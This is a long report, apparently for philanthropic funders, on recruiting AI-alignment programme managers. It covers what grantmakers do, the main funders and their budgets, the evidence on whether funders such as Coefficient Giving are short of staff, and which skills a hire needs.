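# Recruiting programme managers with alignment expertise for philanthropic funders

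## The job, the funders and the money

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. It is part of technical AI safety, a wider field that also covers ways of limiting the harm a system can do if its goals turn out wrong. Researchers test whether models behave differently when nobody seems to be watching, trace the internal computations behind a model's answers, and try to work out mathematically what a training method will produce. Many work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Others work in universities, government institutes and nonprofits, and the nonprofits depend heavily on philanthropy. Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40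 billion philanthropy boom*, that safety infrastructure such as the nonprofit lab Redwood Research clearly would not exist without donors.

A programme manager designs and runs a portfolio of research grants and largely decides what it funds. Funders also advertise the job as programme officer or programme director. "Grantmaker" is a looser term for anyone who investigates and recommends grants, including junior staff and part-time evaluators. Alignment research has few settled measures of success, so a lot depends on whether the programme manager can tell good work from bad before the results are in.

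### What a programme manager does

Julian Hazell spent two and a half years making grants in AI governance and policy at Coefficient. Soon after leaving, he described the work in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026), dividing it into responding to proposals, generating new ones, and everything else.

Responsive grantmaking, which Hazell calls passive, means judging and reshaping the proposals applicants send in. The grantmaker reads the proposal, investigates it and, if it looks worth funding, writes a recommendation for senior colleagues. Instead of simply approving or rejecting the proposal, a grantmaker can ask for a budget that expands one strand of work and shrinks another, lengthen or shorten the grant, make the second half of the money conditional on milestones, suggest a hire the applicant had not considered, or tell the applicant to be more ambitious.

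In active grantmaking, the grantmaker decides what should exist, then finds people to do it and funds them. This requires a view on which dangers matter most, who is already working on them, what is holding those people back and which gap nobody is filling. Hazell formed his views by reading, by talking to researchers, founders and other funders, and sometimes by thinking about a hard question for a while. A grantmaker can then write a plan for a new organisation and pitch it to possible founders, publish a request for proposals on a neglected question, or persuade an existing grantee to take on a new line of work. Even at a decade-old funder, Hazell found that a week or so of shallow research into an unexamined area could turn up exciting opportunities. He also found active grantmaking the most poorly scoped part of the job, and thought anyone who is not a strong self-starter could easily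 get stuck in it.

Programme managers spend the rest of the week on work that doesn't directly produce grants. They advise grantees on strategy, write memos that shape what their own leadership or the wider field thinks about a funding area, and hire and train other grantmakers. They also introduce people who might work well together, suggest candidates to grantees with vacancies, bring grantees together to discuss a question, and exchange information with other funders. Hazell guessed that all this took a third of his time, and warned that other grantmakers might have had very different experiences.

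His guess is based on his own recollection of a governance portfolio. On the technical side, Hazell quotes Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on Coefficient's technical AI safety team, who says he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals into the pipeline. He writes requests for proposals, pitches research agendas to promising researchers, and steers applicants towards better-aimed or more ambitious plans. A job advertisement that mainly described reading applications would leave out most of this work.

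### Shaping a field or working through a queue

People with the same title can do quite different jobs. An officer who processes applications judges whether each one is a better use of the money than the next-best option. A programme manager who shapes a field is responsible for a problem and for whatever the field lacks, including work nobody has applied to do. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger makes much the same distinction between "marginal funders" and "general managers", and says that Coefficient needs to shift its attention towards the second. He writes that many of its best grants were far above its usual threshold, but that there was nothing to fund until staff had recruited a founder or more or less incubated an organisation.

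Berger's example from farm animal welfare is Lewis Bollard, whom Coefficient hired in 2015 while worrying publicly that someone a couple of years out of law school might lack the experience. Berger credits Bollard and his team with improving the lives of billions of animals. In AI safety, Berger points to a $250,000 grant in 2019 for a summer programme that some students were running as a side project. It became MATS, which now trains around 100 people in each of several cohorts a year and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

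Open applications also have advantages. EA Funds, which runs pooled donation funds connected to effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does the most good), argues that starting from a funder's view works well for ideas someone already knows about, while open applications bring in a wider range. Its staff expect a meaningful share of their best grants to be ones they would not have known to ask for. Berger concedes part of this, warning against funders who think they have all the answers and fit grantees into their plans like subcontractors. He also says that creating a new grantee takes far more labour per dollar at the start than expanding an old one.

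The evidence for field-shaping is thin. Coefficient picked its own success stories and doesn't say how many funder-led projects failed. Hazell says that many of the most impressive wins he knows of are too sensitive to describe. These cases make it plausible that one person with good judgement and a budget can change a field, but they don't show how a programme manager should divide their time between soliciting proposals and reading them.

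### From donor to grantee

Money for alignment research usually passes from a donor to a funder's staff, then to the grantee once an approver agrees, and someone can refuse at every step.

The donor's refusals tend to cover whole categories. Coefficient's main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. But Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy centre, that other donors supplied more than $200 million in 2025. Donors sometimes firmly oppose things their grantmakers would like to support. Hazell did not find this a huge issue, but he knew people who had much more trouble with it. Candidates for programme manager posts would do well to ask about such preferences early.

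The proposal then goes to the programme manager, who can reject it on its merits or for lack of time to look into it. If the programme manager wants to fund it, someone more senior has to agree, sometimes the chief executive. Hazell points out that a grant that looks obviously good to someone who has spent months in a sub-area may not look that way to an executive with many other duties. Part of the programme manager's job is therefore to argue for grants within the organisation.

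According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the primary investigator. Twelve days after first talking to the funder, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman got approval for an initial $10 million towards an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. With fewer approvers, the outcome depends more on the judgment of whoever investigates the grant, so a bad hire does more harm.

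Finally, the grantee can refuse. An applicant may dislike the reshaped budget, or a researcher with a good job may not want to leave it to found something. This seldom matters much in responsive grantmaking, where the applicant asked for the money, but it can end the whole project in active grantmaking. A programme manager whom researchers already know and respect therefore has an advantage over a clever stranger.

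Some funders recommend grants for donors to make. Longview Philanthropy mostly works this way with wealthy donors, who keep the final say, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund organises a process in which evaluators make recommendations to its donors.

### The main employers

| Funder | What it funds | Latest yearly giving to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) | Technical safety, governance, security and training programmes, alongside global health, farm animal welfare and other causes | $351 million committed in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building; over $1 billion expected in 2026 |
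| Longview Philanthropy | Grants it recommends to major donors, plus its own AI funds | Over $60 million in 2025 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Work on humanity's long-term survival, mostly AI risk, with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | About $35 million in 2025 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Grants and investments in AI safety and related areas | About $30 million in 2025; $100 million planned for 2026 |
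| Schmidt Sciences | Academic science, with AI safety as a small part | About $10 million in 2025 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Small grants to individuals and new projects; closing in 2026 | About $3 million in 2025 |
| Astralis Foundation | AI safety grants | No figure; Hazell calls it newer and smaller, but growing |

Coefficient reported its own figures, while those for the other funders are rough estimates based largely on public announcements and staff posts. Coefficient counts commitments, which it may pay out over several years. Its recent grant to Redwood, for instance, is more than $70 million over two years.

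The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure. EA Funds is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund, which has about $1 million in seed money and typically makes grants below $150,000. Its full-time head, Lowe Lundin, used to lead AI grantmaking at Astralis. Hazell has moved from Coefficient to Astralis. The field is small, and funders often hire experienced grantmakers from each other.

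The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is a newer employer that may become more important than most of those in the table. It has made "AI resilience" one of its main areas and has already hired a senior programme leader from Coefficient, though for work on disease.

### Why demand is rising

Some of the growth has already happened. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. This somewhat surprised its own leadership. Berger had written in March that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026 because staff would be busy seeding new organisations. In its later update, Coefficient said staff time was the main thing keeping it from doing more.

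Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, a pledge that Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values at $112 billion at the listing price. In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of about $3.7 billion for each founder's wealth, which would have made the same pledge worth roughly $21 billion. Its value moves with the share price and could fall as quickly as it rose. Anthropic's 5,300 employees are a further source of money, and the company matches their gifts of shares, but many of them cannot sell or donate most of their stock until spring 2027.

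Anthropic has itself pledged to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the listing price. Little of that may reach alignment researchers outside the company. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic made the commitment subject to stockholder approval, kept its safety research in-house, and gave help for workers displaced by AI as an example of what the fund might do. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, noted that Anthropic had disclosed little about which organisations or issues the fund would support.

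The largest figure in circulation is a projection Berger gave Smith in September, that new giving might come to "$40-ish billion" a year. He based it on an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. It assumes that the listings go ahead and that the new donors spend 10% of their assets every year. In a July conversation with the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich, published in the magazine Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger put those assets at perhaps $400 billion, about half of it with the OpenAI Foundation. He called the 10% rate "not a crazy assumption" and stressed that the range of outcomes was much wider than one number can show. In October, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) valued the foundation's stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion.

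Reich objected that in earlier waves of new wealth, the rich gave away about 1% or 1.5% a year. At that rate, $400 billion would produce $4 billion to $6 billion a year. The comparison is a little unfair, since his rates describe giving out of private wealth and much of the $400 billion already belongs to a foundation or is under pledge. But money can also sit for years in a donor-advised fund, an account that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction and sets no deadline for passing the money to a charity. Reich also saw a case for a higher figure, because donors who expect AI to transform the world within a decade have every reason to spend before it does.

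Only part of this money will go to AI safety. Competing causes include global health, extreme poverty and animal welfare. A July article in Fortune (2026) described a farm-animal campaign that raised $2.3 million and whose organisers held informal dinners at AI companies to interest their staff. Nobody has a reliable estimate of AI safety's share. If it were a twentieth, Berger's figure would imply $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Reich's rates would imply $200 million to $300 million, which would be useful but well short of what Coefficient already gives. For a funder deciding whether to hire this winter, the growth in actual commitments is a more reliable basis than either projection.

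How much of the new money would need programme managers depends on where donors send it. Reich has found that wealthy people in Silicon Valley want to give highly effectively, within their lifetimes and without a huge staff, and he thinks they can usually have two of the three. One way to avoid this trade-off is to give through an organisation like Coefficient and use its staff. Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow the advice of existing organisations like his. The other donors will have to find their own people to judge technical proposals, or give without that help.

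## Working out whether a funder is short of programme managers

A funder with money left over at the end of the year may have too few people to judge proposals. It may also have received too few good proposals, set a standard that hardly anyone meets, or left finished recommendations waiting for a busy executive. Another programme manager would help to judge proposals and might find more good projects, but would only lengthen the executive's queue. These situations look much alike from outside. Most of the public evidence comes from a single funder, Coefficient Giving, whose staff were trying to attract applicants when they wrote it.

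### How many people do the work

In March 2026 Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in closely related jobs brought his total to 70 to 90. He said that the estimate took him 20 minutes and that he had low confidence in it, but people who cite the number tend to omit this warning. The estimate also covers governance and policy grants, so the number of people who judge alignment research must be smaller.

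*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) collects about three years of posts and documents on hiring in the field. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient's technical AI safety team tripled over a similar period. Zurek guesses that funders may struggle to grow faster than this without losing quality, and warns that the material on grantmakers relies heavily on posts by Coefficient's staff.

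The technical team was very small before it tripled. It had three grantmakers in 2021, and all three left for other roles that year. Ajeya Cotra rebuilt the programme from early 2023 and led it in 2024. She now assesses risks from advanced AI at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. When only one or two people cover a whole field for a funder, the funder loses much of its knowledge of that field whenever one of them leaves.

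By November 2025 the team had three grant investigators and expected to make more than $140 million in grants that year, up from $40 million in 2024. Staff and grants had grown at roughly the same rate, and the team believed that each dollar was doing about as much good as before. If that is right, the new staff were not just funding progressively weaker proposals. But the field was also growing quickly, and the team was assessing its own work.

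### What happened when the technical team tried to hire

That November the team set out to hire three or four more grantmakers. It wanted people who could succeed in a research career, but had found that most of them don't want to leave research. When Coefficient made Jake Mendel an offer a year earlier, he was the only candidate still under consideration.

Coefficient has not announced how many people it hired in the round, but its staff profiles give a rough idea. Matt MacDermott, a research scientist at the nonprofit LawZero, and Aidan Ewart, an undergraduate who had also been an Anthropic Fellow, both joined as grantmakers in January 2026. Erin Robertson, who had founded the AI safety charity Arcadia Impact, followed in May. Ben Bateman also joined in May, but as chief of staff rather than as a grantmaker. The round closed on 1 December, so the two who joined in January may have come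 from an earlier search. The profiles therefore suggest that the round produced between one and three grantmakers, against a target of three or four.

The team may also have lost Mendel, whom Coefficient now lists under Short Timelines Special Projects, a team that concentrates on what will matter most if very powerful AI arrives within a few years. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page advertising fellowships with the technical team, still lists him as one of that team's programme officers. Including the other programme officer listed there, Max Nadeau, and the director, Peter Favaloro, the technical team has five or six people to handle a portfolio that exceeded $150 million in 2025. Fellows provide some temporary help by investigating grants and scoping out new projects under a mentor.

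This evidence is thin, but it concerns the right kind of candidate. The team was able to hire people with technical backgrounds, including one at the start of a career, though it hired them a few at a time and probably fell short of what it wanted.

### The 1,500 applicants

The best-known claim of a shortage concerns a different group of jobs. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient's governance and policy team, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026) that Coefficient routinely closes hiring rounds with fewer hires than it planned. When a strong candidate declines an offer, he said, Coefficient often hires nobody instead, and the millions that person would have directed sit in an account for another year.

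He was promoting a round in which Coefficient Giving hoped to fill more than ten posts in governance, biosecurity, training programmes, special projects and the executive office, but none on its technical AI safety team. *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, Coefficient Giving's advertisement for the round (GCR stands for global catastrophic risks), said that candidates did not need technical expertise, except for a few specialist posts such as one in information security. The round may tell us something about the supply of able generalists, but it is weak evidence about the supply of people who can judge alignment research.

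Coefficient extended the deadline by a week because of what Muehlhauser called "insufficient applications". A commenter later posted the rejection email, in which Coefficient said it had received more than 1,500 applications, or more than 150 for each of the ten posts. The commenter concluded that the bottleneck was imaginary. A broader charge in the same thread was that an organisation is not short of talent if it turns away even one qualified person over some vague idea of "fit".

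A funder can receive many applications and still be short of programme managers if few of the applicants could do the job. Even the commenter who made the charge about "fit" accepted that most applications were probably AI-written and came from people who knew nothing about the field. The email gave candidates some idea of what had set the successful ones apart, namely earlier involvement with AI safety or biosecurity, a well-reasoned proposal for a project to fund, and a strong short assignment. To settle the dispute, Coefficient would need to publish how many people reached the final stage, how many received offers and how many accepted. The critics are right that "insufficient applications" was a misleading way to describe too few strong ones, particularly from a funder that had urged people who doubted their qualifications to apply anyway.

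When asked why Coefficient didn't simply hire the runner-up, Muehlhauser replied that it sometimes does, but that the runner-up often falls below its hiring bar, the level of expected performance below which a funder leaves a post empty. One of his reasons for the bar is that managers' time is scarce. Elsewhere in the thread, he said that Coefficient can take on only so many early-career grantmakers before it needs more experienced people to manage them. Hazell agreed in the comments on Muehlhauser's post that senior people are much more of a bottleneck. A funder in this position should fill the senior post first, because another junior grantmaker would add to its managers' workload.

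### Why good organisations still lack money

A commenter whom others in the thread call Scott raised a harder problem for Muehlhauser. If Coefficient had money that it couldn't place for lack of staff, he argued, it could send some to five organisations that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use. These were Palisade, Apollo and METR, which test AI systems for dangerous abilities or behaviour; MATS, a training programme; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. Scott had worked as a temporary evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose evaluators direct millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. He argued that either this approach works and Coefficient could do the same, or it does harm and the fund should stop.

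Muehlhauser would not discuss particular organisations, but offered four reasons why a good one might still be short of money:

- It wants to depend less on Coefficient, so what it lacks is other people's money.
- It could do some good with a larger budget, but less than Coefficient's other options would do.
- It found room to expand soon after its last grant, and Coefficient can't afford to reinvestigate every grantee every few months.
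- It is waiting for a renewal or expansion that nobody has time to investigate.

Only the last two reflect a shortage of staff. The first needs more funders, and the second comes from a decision about how good a grant has to be. Muehlhauser's answer explains how funding gaps and a staff shortage can coexist, but he did not say how many cases fall under each reason, so we can't tell how much of the gap more staff would close. Another commenter added that Coefficient had already funded almost all of Scott's five, most of them within the past year. A funder can easily repeat the exercise by listing its own grantees that want more money and writing the reason beside each name.

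In his reply about the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he narrowed the original claim. He expected his own team to spend most of the new staff time on strategy and active grantmaking, which take much more time and background knowledge than responding to incoming applications. He mainly lacked people to think up projects and recruit founders.

Another reader asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate grants less thoroughly. It has since shortened its investigations, reduced the number of approvers and dropped steps that caused delay. Two of its staff led a project in the spring to speed up grantmaking, but it still reports a shortage of staff. A funder that hasn't tried simplifying its procedures can't tell how much of its backlog comes from having too few people.

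### Twenty-eight people per grantmaker

One sceptic in the same thread estimated how many grantees each grantmaker has to look after. The commenter extrapolated from an older estimate to get about 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety, and took 50 grantmakers as a plausible figure from Hazell's range. That gives 28 people per grantmaker, or about three grantees if an average organisation has ten staff, which doesn't sound overwhelming. Many of the 1,400 need no grants because they work at frontier labs or in government, and many grants are renewals that should take little time.

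The inputs are uncertain. With the same 1,400 people and the full spread of Hazell's two counts, the answer could be anything from about 16 to 47. A Coefficient grantmaker, replying in a personal capacity, thought that 1,400 was too low and counted the wrong people. Much of the job is drawing new people into AI safety, so the relevant number is how many people could do useful work if funded. Renewals can also involve real work. The grantmaker gave the example of a colleague who worked closely with Heron AI Security, a group that builds up the field of AI security, on a shortlist of pressing problems that Heron's new programmes now address.

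The sceptic objected that nearly everybody could work on AI safety given the money, so counting all of them would make any number of grantmakers look too small. That is a good objection to the proposed substitute, but the original ratio is still flawed because it measures the size of the existing field and leaves out the useful projects that nobody is pursuing.

### If the good proposals run out

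How much those missing projects matter depends on whether grantmakers can get them started. Another participant sorted funders by whether they have plenty of money and plenty of strong applicants. A funder with many strong applicants but little money needs some grantmakers to set priorities, but perhaps not many. If it has plenty of both, its existing staff can lower their standards slightly and fund more people, although a reply pointed out that legal and administrative work grows with the number of grants, even when the grants are small. If it has plenty of money but few strong applicants, extra staff would have little to read, so they would help only if active grantmaking works.

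The participant thought that this last situation was closest to Coefficient's. They argued that field-building is usually hard, so active grantmaking probably is too, and that anyone thinking of joining should ask for much better evidence that it succeeds. A commenter who had worked with a startup incubator similarly argued that founding one organisation yourself is usually more effective than getting other people to found a couple, because a vision is hard to pass on and talented people are generally busy with something just as good.

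Some support for this diagnosis comes from a forum comment by Favaloro, a member of the technical team, written when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy. He agreed that difficulty hiring technical grantmakers had limited its technical grants. But when he and his colleagues looked for what they were missing, they were "somewhat surprised" at how few excellent grants were ready to fund. He had reason to exaggerate the number, which makes the remark more credible than the usual recruiting appeal. The comment predates much of the recent growth, so the same search might find more today.

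In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Muehlhauser wrote that his organisation had done active grantmaking several times "to (I think) great success". He runs such a programme, however, and his account, like Coefficient's other success stories, leaves out the failures. The post advertised for recruiters to look for founders, and a good recruiter doesn't have to be able to assess alignment research. A funder that knows which projects it wants but can't find anyone to lead them may need a recruiter more than a second programme manager.

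### Why money per head is a poor measure

Funders often express the value of a new grantmaker in dollars. In its May advertisement, Coefficient Giving put the average at more than $10 million a year and said that many people move over $50 million in their first year. That month, Muehlhauser told prospective applicants to expect more than $30 million and plausibly more than $100 million. The technical team's three investigators averaged about $47 million each in 2025. These figures could differ largely because people work on different kinds of grants.

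Suppose, purely for illustration, that a grantmaker has 40 usable weeks in a year. The money moved is 40 divided by the weeks each grant takes, multiplied by the size of the grant:

| Work | Weeks per grant | Size of grant | Grants a year | Money moved a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New proposals | 1.5 | $0.5 million | 27 | $13 million |
| New organisations | 12 | $5 million | 3.3 | $17 million |
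| Renewals | 1 | $3 million | 40 | $120 million |

The person who handles renewals moves seven times as much money as the person who starts organisations, but most established grantees would have received their money anyway after a quicker check by somebody else. The funder should therefore choose which role to hire for by counterfactual impact, the difference a person or grant makes compared with what would have happened without them, rather than by the amount of money moved.

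If the extra attention changes what happens to 5% of the renewal money, half of the money for new proposals and 80% of the money for new organisations, the three jobs make a difference to about $6 million, $7 million and $13 million respectively. Renewals then drop from first place to last. But if only a quarter of the money for new organisations goes to ones that achieve anything, the figure for that job falls to about $3 million, the lowest of the three. These percentages are also invented, but they show why the argument over active grantmaking matters so much more than the sums each person handles.

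A funder that moves towards founding organisations will seem to be doing worse if it is judged by the money it grants per staff member. Shifting ten weeks of work from renewals to new organisations removes $30 million from the yearly total and adds about $4 million. An outsider might conclude that the funder has too many staff just as it is running short of them.

The example also leaves out delay. A grant stuck in a queue may still go out a year later, so the funder may lose a year rather than the whole grant. Coefficient thinks that a year is worth a lot at present, because organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums well. If a donor's wealth is mainly in AI shares, though, a fall in their value could mean that a postponed grant is never made. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that frontier labs will lose something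 like 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes depend heavily on AI. A commenter on his draft reported an AI model's estimate of 10%, but would have guessed higher.

### The Resolution grant

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, to Resolution, is a good test of the arithmetic. Resolution is a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving that aims to do rigorous theoretical and experimental alignment research at closer to the scale of the frontier labs. It started in June 2026, and Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported the grant in the second week of July. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, so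 the talks must have begun by the end of May, before the nonprofit launched.

Resolution was a new organisation, and in the example above a grant to a new organisation takes 12 weeks and moves $5 million. Even if one person at Coefficient had spent the full six weeks on nothing else, they would have moved about $27 million a week, more than 60 times the rate in the table. The grant was larger than everything the technical team had expected to give in 2025. Spread over six grantmakers, it would raise the team's average by $27 million per person, even if nobody had worked harder and the queue was no shorter.

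In the example, new organisations are slow and small because the funder has to find the founder and help work out the plan. A founder who already has a plan and a reputation saves the funder most of that work. The six weeks may also exclude the years staff spent learning enough about the field to recognise a strong proposal quickly. For a decision of this size, slightly better judgement of research could be worth more than several extra people to read applications.

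The conditional part of the grant points to another shortage, of researchers. About a third of the money depends partly on whether Resolution can recruit them. Resolution says it pays well above nonprofit and academic norms but won't match the equity that frontier labs offer. If researchers turn it down, hiring another grantmaker at Coefficient will do little to release the remaining $52 million. The guaranteed part includes a small budget for Resolution to make grants to others at its own discretion, so its researchers will take over a little of the selection work that Coefficient's staff would otherwise do.

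### Signs that more staff would help

A funder's own files are better evidence than these public figures. The clearest sign of a shortage is good proposals that staff turned down or left waiting because nobody had time to look at them. Hazell regularly saw this at Coefficient, with proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund. A funder can check by paying an outside expert to properly assess a random sample of such cases from the past year. If a fair number deserved money, the funder needs more people to investigate proposals. If almost none did, which is roughly what Favaloro's colleagues found when they looked, hiring more people to read proposals won't change much.

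The dates on past grants can also show where delays occur. If proposals wait weeks for a first reading, the funder probably has too few investigators. If the investigation is quick but the recommendation then waits for an executive, the funder should change who can approve grants before it advertises a job. Long delays between approval and payment are for lawyers and operations staff to resolve.

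A funder should also look for subjects within alignment research that nobody on its staff can judge. Coefficient's technical team has acknowledged that it neglects some work because it lacks the time to think about it or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad. One of Mendel's colleagues says the team would have made fewer and weaker grants in alignment theory, and in research on models' internal workings, if Mendel had not joined. Such a gap can justify hiring a specialist even when the general queue is short. It is also easy to miss, because researchers who expect a funder not to understand their work may never apply.

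On the active side, the evidence of a shortage is a list of specific projects that staff wanted to start but dropped. Hazell recalls a steady stream of promising ideas at Coefficient that nobody had time to explore. Each project on the list should have a rough budget and at least one plausible founder, because a general wish to be more ambitious would justify hiring at any time. If the projects are clear but lack founders, hiring a recruiter may be the cheaper first step.

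A funder that is still unsure can bring in temporary help to find out. It could take on a fellow, as Coefficient's technical team does through MATS, or pay outside specialists to review applications part-time, as funders in some other technical fields commonly do. Three months would be enough to see whether the extra people find grants that the funder is glad to have made. If they clear the backlog of applications but find little that the funder wants to support, the shortage is of researchers and founders, and another programme manager is worth hiring only if that person can recruit them.

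## Deciding which abilities one person must have

A funder hiring a programme manager must decide which abilities the person needs on the first day, and which they can learn later or leave to colleagues. Job advertisements and grantmakers' own accounts repeatedly mention technical judgment about alignment research, connections to the people who do it, and grantmaking experience, but very few people have all three.

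### Judging the research

A programme manager with technical judgment can read a proposal and tell whether the experiment could work, whether somebody has already done it, and whether the answer would matter. The less teachable part of this judgment, which researchers call research taste, is the ability to tell, before results are in, which questions and people are worth backing. Coefficient Giving's technical team gives research taste a lot of weight. The team relies heavily on grantmakers' "inside views" about individual grants, and often about entire research agendas, according to *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, the advertisement for its late 2025 hiring round. An inside view is a conclusion someone has reasoned out for themselves rather than taken from an expert.

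Mendel (2025), in *three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, describes a decision that depended on such a view. Jason Gross had asked him for $10,000 for computing power to run an experiment. Mendel talked to Gross several times, urged him to plan something bigger, and eventually gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try to found something ambitious in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what its specification requires. They founded a startup, Theorem, and say they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant. The story comes from a recruiting post, and the successes in it (a place in the startup accelerator Y Combinator and a high valuation) are commercial, so we don't know whether Theorem will make AI safer. Still, few people reading a request for $10,000 would have seen that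 the applicant could use $1 million.

A programme manager without this judgment has to rely on experts. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient, notes in a career review that experts often disagree and that the grantmaker needs enough background to decide whom to trust. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, the alternative is to combine the experts' opinions into a better one, which takes at least as much knowledge. Someone who can do neither will be tempted to back whoever is best known or to avoid the subject.

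A commenter on Mendel's post thinks Coefficient already has this problem. After three calls with its staff, the commenter concluded that Coefficient could fund the work favoured by people who understand the hard parts of alignment, but mostly doesn't, because most of its grantmakers lack that understanding. One grantmaker who had that understanding, and could hold to it when colleagues disagreed, might double the amount of very well-directed money. That is a guess, and it assumes the commenter's side is right about which parts are hard, which researchers dispute. The commenter also admits that most of the people they have in mind are not very good at making the case for experimental work on today's models in terms its supporters would accept.

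Two candidates who know the field equally well could build very different portfolios. A funder should therefore name the part of the field it wants covered, rather than ask only for "alignment expertise", and find out how each candidate views the problem.

Technical judgment probably takes longer to acquire than the other two abilities, but Coefficient asks for only roughly six months to two years of relevant experience for its most junior technical post. That includes any period in which someone spent much of their time thinking, talking or reading about technical AI safety, such as a research master's degree on alignment or a mentorship programme. For the most senior post, Coefficient typically asks for five years or more. These are rules of thumb, and nobody seems to have measured how fast people's judgment improves.

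### Knowing the researchers

Programme managers use their contacts to check what applicants say about themselves and to find people who haven't applied. Applicants have good reason to overstate their record, so grantmakers also talk to people who have worked closely with them. 80,000 Hours describes a grantmaker who travelled abroad and persuaded a researcher to leave a corporate job to help run an AI safety organisation. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient recalls giving seed funding to two researchers who were leaving a major lab. Both had other offers, and she thinks the grant would probably not have happened if Coefficient had been slower. A programme manager who first has to find out who the researchers are will struggle to move that fast.

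Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, describes how a grantmaker who doesn't know people well enough can pitch a project to someone, persuade them to apply, and then realise during the evaluation that the applicant is the wrong person and has to be refused. This wastes the applicant's time and may make other researchers less willing to listen to the next pitch. Kim adds that active grantmaking assumes the grantmaker already knows suitable people.

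A commenter on Kim's essay distrusts all references, because people have little incentive to be honest in them and a software engineer's colleagues can't know whether that person would make a good founder. A network helps with honesty, since an old colleague is more likely to be frank in private than a stranger is in a formal reference, but it does little to help colleagues judge how someone would do in a different role.

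Contacts a programme manager made before taking the job may be more useful than those made afterwards. Many researchers will gladly meet someone who controls a budget, but they also have a reason to be agreeable. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that positive feedback was hard to believe for this reason. Old friends may also apply for money, which creates a conflict of interest.

It is less clear how much of a network a candidate needs. In a footnote to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser says that much of his team's success in creating new grantees came from finding people outside its immediate networks. His team works on governance, where a good organiser from outside may be able to lead a project. A research organisation needs a leader whom researchers will agree to work for, so his experience may not fully apply there. But it suggests that a programme manager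 who is willing to search can make up for some missing contacts.

Building a network from nothing can take years. In *A Conversation on the final day of Inkhaven*, a discussion among three participants in a writing residency, one participant compares entering AI safety to assimilating into a culture and says it takes several years of moving between fellowships. This is only an impression, since the participants were mostly looking at funders from outside. Someone already in the field builds a network faster once in the job. Alex Lawsen, a senior programme officer at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours that a board member might see the inside of one organisation while a grantmaker could see ten.

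### Experience of giving money away

80,000 Hours gives an example that blends a few real cases. An applicant's last project fell apart because they screamed at their subordinates, but they have since had anger management training and seem to get along with their current team. The grantmaker has to decide whether to count this against the proposal and, if the grant goes ahead, how to monitor the situation. Knowing the research helps little with these decisions, but someone who has made grants for years may have seen how similar cases turned out, and will have a better idea of which conditions are practical.

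Inexperienced grantmakers can also be too gentle. 80,000 Hours heard several stories of grantees who hadn't understood earlier warnings and were shocked to lose their funding. Looking early for reasons to reject an application is common sense, but it also takes practice. One grantmaker looks first for whatever would make him say no fastest, so that weak applicants get a quick answer and he can spend his time on strong ones. Mistakes in these areas are serious, but a more experienced colleague who knows nothing about alignment can catch many of them by reading a draft email or questioning a budget.

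People seem to learn this part of the job fairly quickly. Muehlhauser names four grantmakers, including Hazell, whom his team hired straight from undergraduate study or during or after graduate school. He says all four moved a lot of money and contributed to the team's strategy within their first 18 months. He chose both the hires and the examples, so these four may not be typical. They were also again on the governance team, and technical hires might take longer.

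Grantmaking is harder to learn outside a funder. The Inkhaven participants observed that policy researchers publish their work, while grantmakers keep their reasoning in private documents that funders will show to a new colleague but won't publish. An established funder can therefore teach a newcomer from its own past decisions, but a new funder has no such records, so it has more reason to want someone who has made grants before.

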